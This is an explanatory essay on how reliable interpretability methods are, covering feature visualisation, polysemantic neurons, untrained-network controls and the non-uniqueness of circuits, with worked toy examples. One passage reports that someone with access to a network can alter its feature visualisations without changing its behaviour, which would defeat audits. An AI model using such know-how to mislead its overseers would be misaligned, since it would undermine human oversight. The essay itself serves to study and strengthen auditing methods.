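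In the tiny network, x1 and x2 could be the brightness of two pixels, each between 0 and 10. The search for an image that maximises h1, which is x1 − x2 or zero if that is negative, might start at (5, 4), where h1 is 1. Brightening the first pixel raises h1 and brightening the second lowers it, so the next image is (6, 3), where h1 is 3. After a few more steps the search stops at (10, 0), where h1 is 10 and can't go any higher. The first pixel is now white and the second is black, which is a fair summary of what raises h1.

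The same search for h2 ends at (10, 10). The picture is just as clear, even though h2 has no effect on the output, because feature visualisation finds inputs that activate a unit and doesn't test the unit's effect on the output.

With real images, an unrestricted search often ends in something close to static, which excites the unit strongly but doesn't look like anything recognisable. Researchers therefore add restrictions that favour smoother, more natural images. The result is easier to look at, but its resemblance to fur or an eye may come partly from the restrictions rather than the unit.

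The simpler alternative is to run the network on a large collection of photographs and keep the few that activate the unit most strongly. These images are easy to recognise, but things occur together in photographs. Almost every picture of a dog's eye also contains a dog's face, so nobody can tell from nine photographs of dogs which of the two the unit responds to. A synthetic image is supposed to contain only what activates the unit, so its supporters thought it would show the *cause* of an activation.

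### Guessing which patch matters

Someone who knows what causes a unit to respond should be able to predict how its response changes when part of the image is covered. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They used InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier that interpretability researchers have studied more closely than almost any other.

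For each trial they took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each partly covered by a square patch. The patch was placed where it reduced the unit's activation most in one copy and least in the other. People had to choose the copy that still excited the unit more. Before choosing, most of them saw nine reference images for the unit: synthetic visualisations, strongly exciting photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important spot. One group saw no reference images.

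People shown feature visualisations chose correctly 68 ± 4 per cent of the time, compared with 60 ± 3 per cent for people shown no reference images and 50 per cent for guessing. People shown other kinds of reference image, including ordinary photographs, chose correctly 66 to 67 per cent of the time.

The group without pictures could do better than chance because a patch over the main object usually matters more than a patch over the sky. The visualisations' benefit over that group was about 8 points, and photographs gave nearly as much. Without that group for comparison, 68 per cent would have looked like an 18-point benefit from the visualisations. Hase and colleagues' leakage score subtracts what a reader can guess from the input alone for the same reason.

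The researchers had made the task as easy as they could by using the most and the least harmful positions for the patch, and people still got almost a third of the answers wrong. Most participants were crowd workers who spent about seven seconds on each trial, which may have lowered their scores. But two of the researchers, who knew the task thoroughly, also took the test and did only slightly better. Photographs helped them more than visualisations did. They got 73 per cent right with photographs, 69 per cent with visualisations and 62 per cent with neither.

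So the pictures contain some information about cause. The experiment found no sign that the synthetic ones contain more of it than photographs do, although this supposed advantage was the main argument for making them.

### Different routes through the network

One possible reason is that a synthetic image and a photograph can excite the same unit in different ways. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023, published at ICML 2024), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues studied what happens in the layers before the unit.

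The researchers chose units in the last layer of InceptionV1 because each is known to stand for a class, such as "cat". A good visualisation of the cat unit should contain features such as paws and whiskers, so it should activate the same earlier units as photographs of cats. The researchers measured how similar the activations for visualisations and photographs were in each layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

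Through about the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity was close to 0. In those layers, a visualisation of a cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza was. The similarity rose only in the last third, near the unit that the search was meant to excite.

A difference in the earliest layers might be harmless, since a drawing of a cat has different edges and textures from a photograph but is still recognisably a cat. It is more of a problem in the middle layers, which Olah and colleagues had described as responding to parts of objects and complex concepts. If the visualisation showed what makes the network recognise a cat, those layers should respond to it much as they do to a photograph of one.

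The comparison covers a whole layer at once, so it could miss a few important units that respond the same way to both kinds of image. It also covers only last-layer units in one network. Within those limits, it undermines using a visualisation to explain how the network arrived at "cat" for a real photograph. Both images activate the same unit, but the search built the visualisation to do that. Treating its success as evidence of how photographs activate the unit would therefore be circular.

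### What a maximum leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for caution. A unit's activation is a function of the input, and feature visualisation searches for the input where that function is highest. We can infer very little about a function's other values from the location of its maximum.

Take two units that each add up two pixels, again with a brightness between 0 and 10:

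```
unit A = 0.8·x1 + 0.2·x2
unit B = 0.2·x1 + 0.8·x2
```

| Image (x1, x2) | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | 10 | 10 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (10, 0) | 8 | 2 |
| (0, 10) | 2 | 8 |

Both units respond most to an image of two white pixels and least to an image of two black ones, and their highest and lowest values match. But an image with only the first pixel white excites unit A strongly and unit B hardly at all. Someone with perfect visualisations of both units could not tell them apart or predict whether either would respond to that image.

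The paper proves this for much larger families of functions. Suppose a person knows a function's highest and lowest points and wants to predict its value for some other input. If they guess halfway between the two extremes, they will be wrong by at most half the range. No other method of using the visualisations can guarantee a better result, because for every function in the family there is another with the same extremes on which that method does at least as badly as the halfway guess. This holds for neural networks in general, and even for functions that only ever rise as their inputs rise. In most cases the person can't even be sure whether the value will be nearer the top or the bottom. The exceptions are very simple functions, such as a straight line with a single input, where two points determine every value in between.

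The theorem concerns what can be guaranteed for an arbitrary function, and a trained network isn't arbitrary. People in the occlusion experiment gained 8 points from looking at extreme images, so on average real units behave more predictably than the worst case. But the theorem does mean that trusting a visualisation requires other evidence, such as knowledge of the unit's structure or a test on ordinary inputs.

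Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter these pictures while leaving its behaviour on ordinary images almost unchanged. A regulator therefore shouldn't rely on the pictures to audit a model that someone else trained. For other purposes, the researchers suggest using visualisations to come up with ideas about a unit and confirming those ideas with another method.

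### The cat, the car and the V

The best-known pictures of a single unit, or neuron, come from InceptionV1 and show cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's introduction *what are polysemantic neurons* uses them to illustrate a *polysemantic* neuron, one that several different features can activate. As far as anyone could tell, the cats and the cars were unrelated.

Researchers explained such neurons by *superposition*, the theory that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated things in the same ones. If so, a picture of a single neuron would be of little use, because the network could just as well have combined cats with something other than cars. This is one reason many researchers turned from neurons to sparse autoencoders.

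Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, helped to establish that view and now thinks it was mostly a mistake. Cammarata published a 26,000-word essay about it in October 2026. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's report on the essay, Cammarata now says that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape common to cats and cars.

If that is right, the pictures were accurate and people had described them badly. But pictures of cats and cars fit either reading. Researchers could tell the readings apart with images for which they predict different responses, such as a V-shaped neckline, or a cat in a pose where no V is visible. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) gives the older view some support, because it found that sparse autoencoders can split some of the network's polysemantic neurons into simpler features. But someone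 could also split a genuine V detector into "V on a cat" and "V on a car", so this finding isn't decisive either.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata reports retraining InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100 per cent in the new version. Superposition predicts that a smaller network will mix more unrelated things, so Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, where the larger ones had a neuron for each kind.

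This is better evidence than a new description of an old picture, because the result could have been the opposite. It supports the view that InceptionV1 is messy because of its design, not because neural networks tend to be. But Cammarata both built and judged the networks, and "easy to interpret" is a judgement about how easily a person can find a description.

Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. A neuron in such a model can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, and the audit treated these two directions, or poles, separately. About 90 per cent of poles had one main job, often with smaller related ones. Another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

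Some of the difference depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron's strongest inputs might have called them unrelated, while someone who had watched it develop would call them one family. Both would be describing the same activations, and a generous enough reader can find a resemblance among almost any inputs. Cammarata admits that the percentages shift with the thresholds and says that nobody should rely on them too heavily.

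### From a good description to a prediction

A description that makes predictions is harder to reinterpret to fit the evidence. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested such descriptions on a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron studied, and a second model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage of text. The second model distinguished passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

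Random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron responds to tennis, the description "sport" would also separate its passages from most random ones. Another of their tests is more demanding. The agents had to use a description to write new text that would excite the neuron, and the text they wrote excited neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read). This is feature visualisation in words, with the important difference that the description came first and the exciting text had to follow from it.

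Tigges and colleagues also partly answer the objection that you can't learn much about a function from its maximum. They switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations each time the model ran, and the model's average error in predicting text rose by only 2.9 per cent. If most of a neuron's influence comes from its strongest activations, looking only at those is less of a problem. But an average can hide rare cases, which may be what an auditor is looking for. The strongest 7.8 per cent also cover far more inputs than the nine people usually see, and the researchers say some neurons really are polysemantic.

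A neuron can have a simple effect on a model's output even when the inputs that activate it look unrelated. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to a language model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an older model from Meta, makes the word "John" more likely both for a question about a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel, the Gospel of John. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by those inputs. An existing automatic description, based on when the neuron was active, didn't mention John.

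Shone and Dunlap did the study at the AI company Anthropic, Shone as part of its fellowship programme, so this support comes from outside Goodfire. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once no more than about 1 per cent of the time, though it could still do different jobs on different occasions. Their result supports Cammarata's case that neurons are tidy, but it weakens the case for judging a neuron by pictures of what excites it, since such pictures would not have shown what this neuron does.

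### How much of a model this explains

Other researchers doubt that the essay changes much. *Media Monitor*'s summary of the MIT Technology Review report gives three replies. Christopher Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier. The essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field, according to Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who put the share of the best models' inner workings that anyone understands at under 0.01 per cent. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Nanda also thinks that Cammarata uses the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026).

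Potts's first point is weaker now than it was in October. The essay calls itself a working hypothesis, but the two November studies tested parts of it, and those parts held up reasonably well. Potts's second point and Hilton's figure are harder to answer. Cammarata's 90 per cent and Hilton's 0.01 per cent measure different things, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. Cammarata's figure is the share of neurons, or strictly of their poles, that have a single main job. Hilton's is a rough estimate of how much of a model's working anyone understands, including how the neurons act together.

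Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. Shone and Dunlap's results suggest that they matter a good deal, because making the model get a single fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons. In the tiny network, "the difference between the inputs" and "the sum of the inputs" accurately describe h1 and h2, and together they cover every unit. Someone with only those descriptions still couldn't work out the output, because they wouldn't know that the last step doubles one unit's value and multiplies the other's by zero.

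## Comparing the explanation with one drawn from an untrained network

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any account of what it has learned must be false. This makes such a network, called an untrained control, a useful check on heatmaps, probes and feature labels. To test a finding about a trained network, researchers give the same architecture random weights and run the same method on the same inputs. If the finding reappears about as strongly, it doesn't depend on what the trained network learned, which is reason to doubt that it explains that network's behaviour.

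### A dead fish in a brain scanner

Neuroscientists ran a check of this kind in 2009, partly as a joke. According to Scientific American's *Lessons from a Dead Fish*, researchers put a dead Atlantic salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to identify the emotions on their faces. The analysis still found a cluster of activity in the salmon's brain.

A scan consists of about 130,000 small cubes, called voxels, and the software tests each one for a link with the task. If one voxel in 1,000 passes the threshold by chance, about 130 will pass, even in a scan of a dead fish. Statisticians had long known how to correct for the number of tests, but some researchers were still publishing brain images without that correction.

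The same thing can happen with a neural network. The standard version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has 768 units in each layer, and each unit produces one activation per word. Suppose someone averages each unit's activations over each of 300 sentences from film reviews, then tests whether each unit's averages correlate with the review being positive. Suppose also that the units are independent of one another and unrelated to sentiment.

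```
units that pass a 5% significance test      ≈ 768 × 0.05  ≈ 38
typical size of a chance correlation        ≈ 1 / √300    ≈ 0.06
strongest chance correlation among 768      ≈ 3.3 / √300  ≈ 0.19
```

The 3.3 comes from the most extreme of 768 draws from a bell curve, which usually lies a little over 3.3 standard deviations from the middle. A researcher who reports only the best unit can therefore claim to have found a "sentiment neuron" with a correlation of 0.19. A correlation that large would occur by chance in only about one in 1,000 tests, but the researcher ran 768. On 300 new sentences, the unit's correlation will probably be within 0.06 of zero, like that of any other unit.

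One remedy is to divide the 5 per cent significance threshold by 768. This raises the correlation needed from about 0.11 to about 0.23, which rarely occurs by chance. The other remedy is to choose the unit using one set of sentences and measure its correlation on another.

Some brain researchers selected the regions that correlated best with, say, a personality trait, then reported that correlation as their result. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues called this "double dipping" in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009). Begley reported at the time, in *Brain Imaging and (More) Voodoo, But Politer*, that they had found at least one instance in 57 of the 134 brain-scan papers published in five leading journals over a year.

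Selection can bias a result even when it uses a different quantity from the one researchers report. Kriegeskorte's page at the MRC CBU, a brain research institute in Cambridge, describes a simulation in which conditions A and B have the same effect. When the researcher picks voxels where A looks stronger than a third condition, D, A also appears significantly stronger than B, because the picked voxels tend to be those where noise raised A. The difference disappears when the researcher uses independent data to pick the voxels.

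Testing on fresh data rules out flukes like these, but it can't rule out real patterns that have nothing to do with learning. To rule those out, researchers need to compare the explanation with one drawn from the untrained network.

### Heatmaps of networks that know nothing

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied the control to heatmaps. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a trained image classifier, with random numbers layer by layer, from the output to the input, and redrew the heatmaps at each stage.

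Grad-CAM's heatmaps and plain maps of the gradient changed when the network's weights were randomised. Guided Backpropagation failed this test because its heatmaps hardly changed, even when every weight was random. This method computes a gradient for each pixel but discards negative values at each layer on the way back from the output. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's heatmap by Guided Backpropagation's, also failed. The heatmaps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines sharp changes in brightness without using a network.

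In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised over 95 per cent of the wrong labels. Such a network can't have learned which features distinguish a zero from other digits. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence for the network's answer, and a person could easily have accepted this explanation.

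Integrated gradients, the scoring method from the example of the network that adds four numbers, passes the test only if the comparison keeps the plus and minus signs of the scores. When many layers were randomised, its heatmap still showed the outline of a bird, but the scores had lost their original pattern of signs. The outline survives because the method roughly multiplies each pixel's brightness by a gradient. A black pixel has a brightness of zero, so it scores zero whatever the weights are, and a white digit on a black background will show up in the heatmap of any network. When the signs were kept, the correlation between the old and new scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports the same result.

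### What the defenders of heatmaps say

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute the similarity between heatmaps from trained and untrained networks to the test images. If an image contains only a single digit, a correct heatmap highlights the digit, and an untrained network's heatmap may well do so too, because there is nothing else to highlight. The two heatmaps can therefore match even when the method is not at fault.

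They therefore built tasks with a known right answer. In one, each image held two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed this one. It highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for a network with random weights. This shows that its heatmaps can depend on what a network has learned. It doesn't justify relying on the heatmaps in the original experiment, where a user would have seen the same picture with or without the learning.

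Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) make two main criticisms of the test itself in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Several of them helped to invent layer-wise relevance propagation, one of the methods that do badly on the test.

- Noise does well. The test rewards heatmaps that change when the weights change, and a heatmap of random dots changes every time. They prove that such a heatmap gets close to the best possible score on the usual measure of similarity, though it contains no information. This may be part of the reason that plain gradients, which are very noisy, do so well.
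- Randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing built on top of them can respond to it either, so an accurate heatmap should leave the lake blank both before and after.

Another test covers parts of an image in the order its heatmap suggests and measures how far the network's score falls. Guided Backpropagation did better on this test than the gradient methods that beat it on the randomisation test.

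The first point is a good reason not to rank methods by how much their heatmaps change. The second holds only while the network still has some trained layers, and Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps stayed the same even when it had none.

### Features with names but no learning

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on the activations of several open language models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They did the same for copies of each model with random weights.

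A larger language model then wrote a description of each feature after seeing passages that activated it. Each description's score measured how well the model could use it to judge whether the words marked in new passages were the ones that activated the feature. In the largest model studied, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped.

One feature from an untrained Pythia model, for example, got a description that began "Nouns denoting people who train others". The passages that activated it most strongly were about tennis coaches, medical training devices and Asics running shoes, and in each it activated on the word "trainers". The feature had picked out only that word, and the meaning came from the description.

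Heap and colleagues used another control to confirm that the words were responsible. They gave a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word, so the same word had different numbers each time it appeared, and the scores fell to about chance.

They don't conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing. When they measured how many different words each feature responded to, most features in every layer of the random models responded to only one. The later layers of the trained models had broader features, some of which responded to many words and still matched their descriptions. The average score didn't show this difference. Two other studies also favour the method. In an earlier study of one-layer networks, the scores separated trained models from random ones. The other study found that sparse autoencoders extracted much more from a trained chess model than from a random one.

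Researchers can randomise the explainer instead of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on real models but held some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. These restricted versions scored 0.87 for the quality of their descriptions, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. On a test of editing the model's knowledge, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

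The restricted versions were only partly random, because they still learned. In the mildest version, each feature's direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point, on a scale where 1 means identical. The direction could still reach a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature unrelated to that starting point.

The experiment with artificial data is harder to dispute, because the researchers built the activations from 3,200 known features. Four designs of sparse autoencoder each accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations, a respectable agreement score, but three of them found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the best found 43 per cent.

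### Reading sentiment from a random BERT

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) based an experiment on the salmon study. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT with random weights and looked for sentiment in its activations. Several combinations of units correlated with sentiment. Méloux and colleagues call these correlations spurious, and some may be flukes like the 38 units above. But a probe also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it wasn't trained on, which a fluke wouldn't explain.

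They propose a formal test to deal with both kinds of false finding. A researcher runs the method on the trained network and on many random ones, then calculates:

```
p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well)
    -----------------------------------------------------------
                (number of random networks + 1)
```

If 7 of 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, and the finding is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Twenty random networks are enough to reach significance if none of them matches the trained one, since 1/21 is just under 0.05. Someone who tests all twelve of BERT's layers this way still has to correct for twelve tests.

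Méloux and colleagues tried it on three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks each:

| What the probe reads | Model | Random part | Where the trained model clearly does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a film review | BERT | All weights | In no layer |
| Part of speech of a word | BERT | All weights | In the middle layers |
| Location of a named place | Pythia-160M | Everything except the starting numbers for each word | In the final layers |

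In the sentiment experiment, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin. This would have looked like strong evidence that BERT had learned about sentiment if guessing had been the only baseline. The trained model's advantage over the random models did grow in the later layers, so a larger experiment might still find a difference between them.

The result for places is easier to interpret. A probe could account for about 45 per cent of the variation in latitude and longitude using only the starting numbers for each word, which come from training. Adding random layers on top reduced this to about 38 per cent, and trained layers did slightly better than random ones. So the trained layers add much less than the probe's raw score suggests.

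### Why a random network is an awkward control

Unlike the salmon's brain, which contained no information about the photographs, a random network's activations contain a good deal of information about its input, because random weights scramble the input without erasing it. The word "dreadful" always starts as the same list of numbers, and the layers scramble it in the same way whenever the surrounding words are the same. A probe trained on a few hundred labelled reviews can therefore learn which scrambled patterns go with bad reviews, even though the network itself has learned nothing about sentiment.

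A probe can correctly show that sentiment is readable from the activations of a BERT with random weights. But this is not evidence that the activations cause the model's judgement of a review, because an untrained BERT doesn't judge reviews.

The tiny network shows how this can mislead in both directions. Here it is with its first layer replaced by random weights:

```
h1 = max(0, 0.6·x1 + 0.1·x2)
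h2 = max(0, 0.2·x1 + 0.7·x2)
```

For the inputs (3, 1), h1 is 1.9 and h2 is 1.3. A probe that calculates 2.25·h1 − 1.75·h2 gets 2, which is x1 − x2, and the same formula works for all positive inputs. This difference drives the original network's output. But a probe can read it perfectly from both networks, so the comparison would not support a true and important finding.

The claim that a single unit holds the sum of the inputs passes the comparison easily, because h2 holds the sum in the original network and neither unit does in the random one. But h2 has no effect on the output.

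A finding that also appears in random networks may still be true, but its score is not evidence for it. To support the finding, a researcher needs other evidence, such as the effect of changing the activation.

### A low bar

Passing the comparison means only that training changed the result. Méloux and colleagues call the removal of dead-salmon findings "a very low bar for interpretability". Yona and Greenfeld doubt that the test can separate good heatmap methods from bad ones, since both methods they tried passed on suitable images. The heatmaps that looked the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" could pass too, if both changed when the weights did. Some intervention-based methods can also produce explanations of random networks, partly because several incompatible explanations can fit the same network.

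A control is more demanding the more it has in common with the trained network. Méloux and colleagues suggest randomising a single block of layers, using a copy of the network from partway through its training, or keeping the trained network and shuffling the labels that the probe learns from. Each control tests something different, so Méloux and colleagues ask researchers to report which one they used. Several of these controls don't require retraining the network and take very little compute even for large models.

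Neuroscience has moved in the same direction. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) estimates that over 3,000 studies in a decade may have presented known facts about the brain as new discoveries. It proposes building the known facts into a benchmark model and testing each new claim against that model. For a sentiment probe, a suitable benchmark would be a simple classifier that uses only how often each word appears in a review. We already know that words like "dreadful" signal a negative review, so a probe that does no better than this benchmark gives no evidence that the network has learned anything more.

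## Looking for rival explanations that give the same outputs

If an explanation no longer fits once the network's weights are randomised, it must depend on something the network learned. But a different explanation that contradicts it may pass the same check. Researchers can look for such a rival by trying to build one with an equally high agreement score. If they succeed, as with income and area in the loan example, the score is no reason to prefer the original.

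An explanation is *identifiable* if no other candidate passes the test. This depends on the evidence, how strict the test is, and which candidates people will consider. Failing to find a rival means little if nobody looked hard, so the clearest results come from networks small enough for researchers to check every candidate.

### Two ways to compute XOR

XOR is a rule with two inputs, each 0 or 1. The output is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. Four units are more than enough to compute it:

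```
a = max(0, x1 − x2)
b = max(0, x2 − x1)
c = max(0, x1 + x2)
d = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
output = a + b + c − 2·d      (answer 1 if the output is above 0.5)
```

| Inputs (x1, x2) | XOR | a + b | c − 2·d | Full output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If you keep only units a and b, the network still gives the right answer for all four inputs. The same is true if you keep only c and d. But the two pairs suggest different explanations. Units a and b check whether either input is larger than the other, while c and d check whether at least one input is 1 and cancel the result if both are. Each explanation has a perfect agreement score, and the full network does both computations at once.

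There are only 16 ways to keep or remove four units, so anyone can try them all. Six give the right answer every time: the two pairs, three sets of three units, and the full network.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves a general version of this for transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. Under some simplifying assumptions, if two sets of connections barely overlap but contribute almost the same thing to the output, each is a faithful circuit for the task. The theorem assumes the network contains such duplicates, so it doesn't show how common they are.

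### Counting every candidate

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) counted the candidates in small networks that had learned XOR and similar rules by training. The method is the same as with the four units, except that it also cuts individual connections. A network with two inputs, two layers of three units and one output has 18 connections, so there are 262,144 ways to choose which to keep. A computer can run all of them on the four possible inputs.

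For XOR, they found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. A circuit shows where a computation happens but not what it is, so they also counted the ways of interpreting each circuit's units as logic gates, such as AND and OR. Each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. They then worked in the other direction, starting with algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network whose activations followed the algorithms' intermediate steps, and found 159 perfect matches.

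Some of the 45,543 interpretations may differ only in their labels. For example, unit d above computes AND if being active counts as 1 and NOT AND if it counts as 0, but these aren't rival theories. Relabelling can't account for the 85 different circuits, though. Larger networks don't seem to have fewer rival explanations either. The number of valid explanations grew quickly with network size, and a case based on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, had 3,209 circuits.

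### When more inputs don't break the tie

Four inputs are very little evidence, so the obvious remedy is to test the candidate circuits on more inputs. "Which Circuit is it?", a 2026 series of online posts that includes *poking and editing the circuits*, tried this on small networks trained to compute XOR. Several circuits got all four inputs right, and the experimenters compared the best two, numbered 34 and 44.

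They first added small random amounts to the inputs. Every candidate now disagreed with the full network some of the time, but the top two remained close. On a plot, circuit 34 seemed to follow the network less well around the input (0, 0), yet it matched more of the network's answers than circuit 44 did. They then tried inputs far outside the training range, such as (0, 10), for which the answer should still be 1, but these didn't clearly favour one circuit either.

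The first network was trained on noisy inputs. When the experimenters trained another without the noise, the candidates differed more, but their ranking depended on the test. Circuit 44 did better than circuit 47 under noise but worse outside the training range. Under some noise, a few circuits even computed XOR more reliably than the full network. This is a fault in an explanation, which should reproduce the network's mistakes too, although it would be welcome in a replacement for the network.

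The four-unit network shows how rankings can conflict. For the inputs (0, 2), the full network outputs 1. Units a and b alone also output 1, but c and d alone output 0. For (2, 1), the full network outputs 0, which c and d alone reproduce but a and b alone do not. Each pair matches the full network on one test because the network computes something that neither pair computes by itself.

Training without noise constrains a network's behaviour at only four points and leaves the rest to chance. Training with noise constrains more of it, which is probably why the ranking of the candidates changed with the training. The series presents this as a suggestion from toy networks, but it would also be a problem for anyone explaining a large model, because the training data covers only part of what users will type.

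### How to score a circuit in a language model

Researchers can't try every circuit in a language model. Even GPT-2 small, released in 2019, has 32,491 connections between its components under one common way of dividing it up. Researchers instead use search methods and score the circuit they find.

The most studied example is a circuit that Wang and colleagues published in 2023. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". A language model gives every possible next word a number called a logit, and the word with the highest logit is its favourite. The circuit's score is the share of Mary's lead over John that survives when only the circuit is working:

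```
            circuit's logit for "Mary" − circuit's logit for "John"
score  =    ------------------------------------------------------- × 100
             model's logit for "Mary" − model's logit for "John"
```

Wang and colleagues reported 87 per cent. To get such a number, researchers have to switch off, or ablate, the rest of the model. They can set the other activations to zero, or replace them with an average over similar prompts or with the activations from one other prompt, which is called resampling.

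Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in different ways. The original researchers had used averages and switched off whole components. Switching off individual connections instead raised the typical score to well over 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit's output favoured Mary more strongly than the model's did. The score fell when they used resampling instead of averages, and also when they switched things off at every word position instead of only those the circuit specifies.

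Even the order of the arithmetic changed the score. Suppose Mary leads by 4 on one prompt and by 1 on another in the full model, and by 3 and 2 in the circuit. The total lead is 5 in both, so the circuit scores 100 per cent. But if you calculate a percentage for each prompt first, you get 75 and 200, which average 137.5. In the real data, the circuit scored tens of thousands of per cent on a few prompts. A good average can therefore come from large errors in both directions, and a circuit like that doesn't explain what the model did on any particular prompt.

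Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no single right way to switch off parts of a model, and they show why with a tiny network compiled from a known program. One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero destroys that information, so the connection belongs in the circuit, but resampling replaces the information with an identical copy from another input, so the connection can be left out. Each circuit is correct for a different question. In GPT-2, zeroing tests for everything the model needs, including whatever makes it produce a name at all. Replacing activations with their average over similar prompts leaves that part running and isolates the choice between the two names.

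Later experiments have found the same kind of disagreement. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, picked 12 neurons that mattered when a small Qwen model chose between two capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons did nothing. This could mean that the neurons store facts about capitals, or only that the model needs them to be on. Replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. This supports the second explanation, and Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons carried information about particular capitals, such as Paris.

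Researchers also choose whether a component in the circuit keeps all its outgoing connections or only the ones in the circuit. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that keeping all of them raised a circuit's accuracy by between 22 and 85 percentage points, depending on the model. The extra accuracy came from connections that the explanation had left out.

### Many circuits, perhaps one mechanism

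These choices would matter less if they all led to similar circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tests whether two competent analysts would find similar circuits if they studied the same model with the same software but chose different reasonable settings. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on GPT-2 small and the task with the two names. A fixed program turned each resulting circuit into a short claim of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, for instance that the behaviour depends on a few connections in the late layers.

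Of these analyses, 7,561 produced a claim. Two of them picked at random disagreed 73.2 per cent of the time, and the median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of their connections. The most common claim, at 41.1 per cent, was that the behaviour was located in the early layers. The second most common, at 28.5 per cent, was that it was located in the late layers.

Much of the disagreement was about the size of the circuits. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only the layers they pointed to, the claims differed 27.1 per cent of the time. For random circuits the figure was 38.2 per cent, so the analyses agreed more often than chance would explain. But the 27.1 per cent understates the disagreement among smaller circuits, which are the ones a person might hope to understand. It also counts circuits with 5,000 or more connections, which all led to the same claim, as did random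 circuits that large. The study covers one old model and one task, and more than half of the analyses dropped out because no circuit met their threshold.

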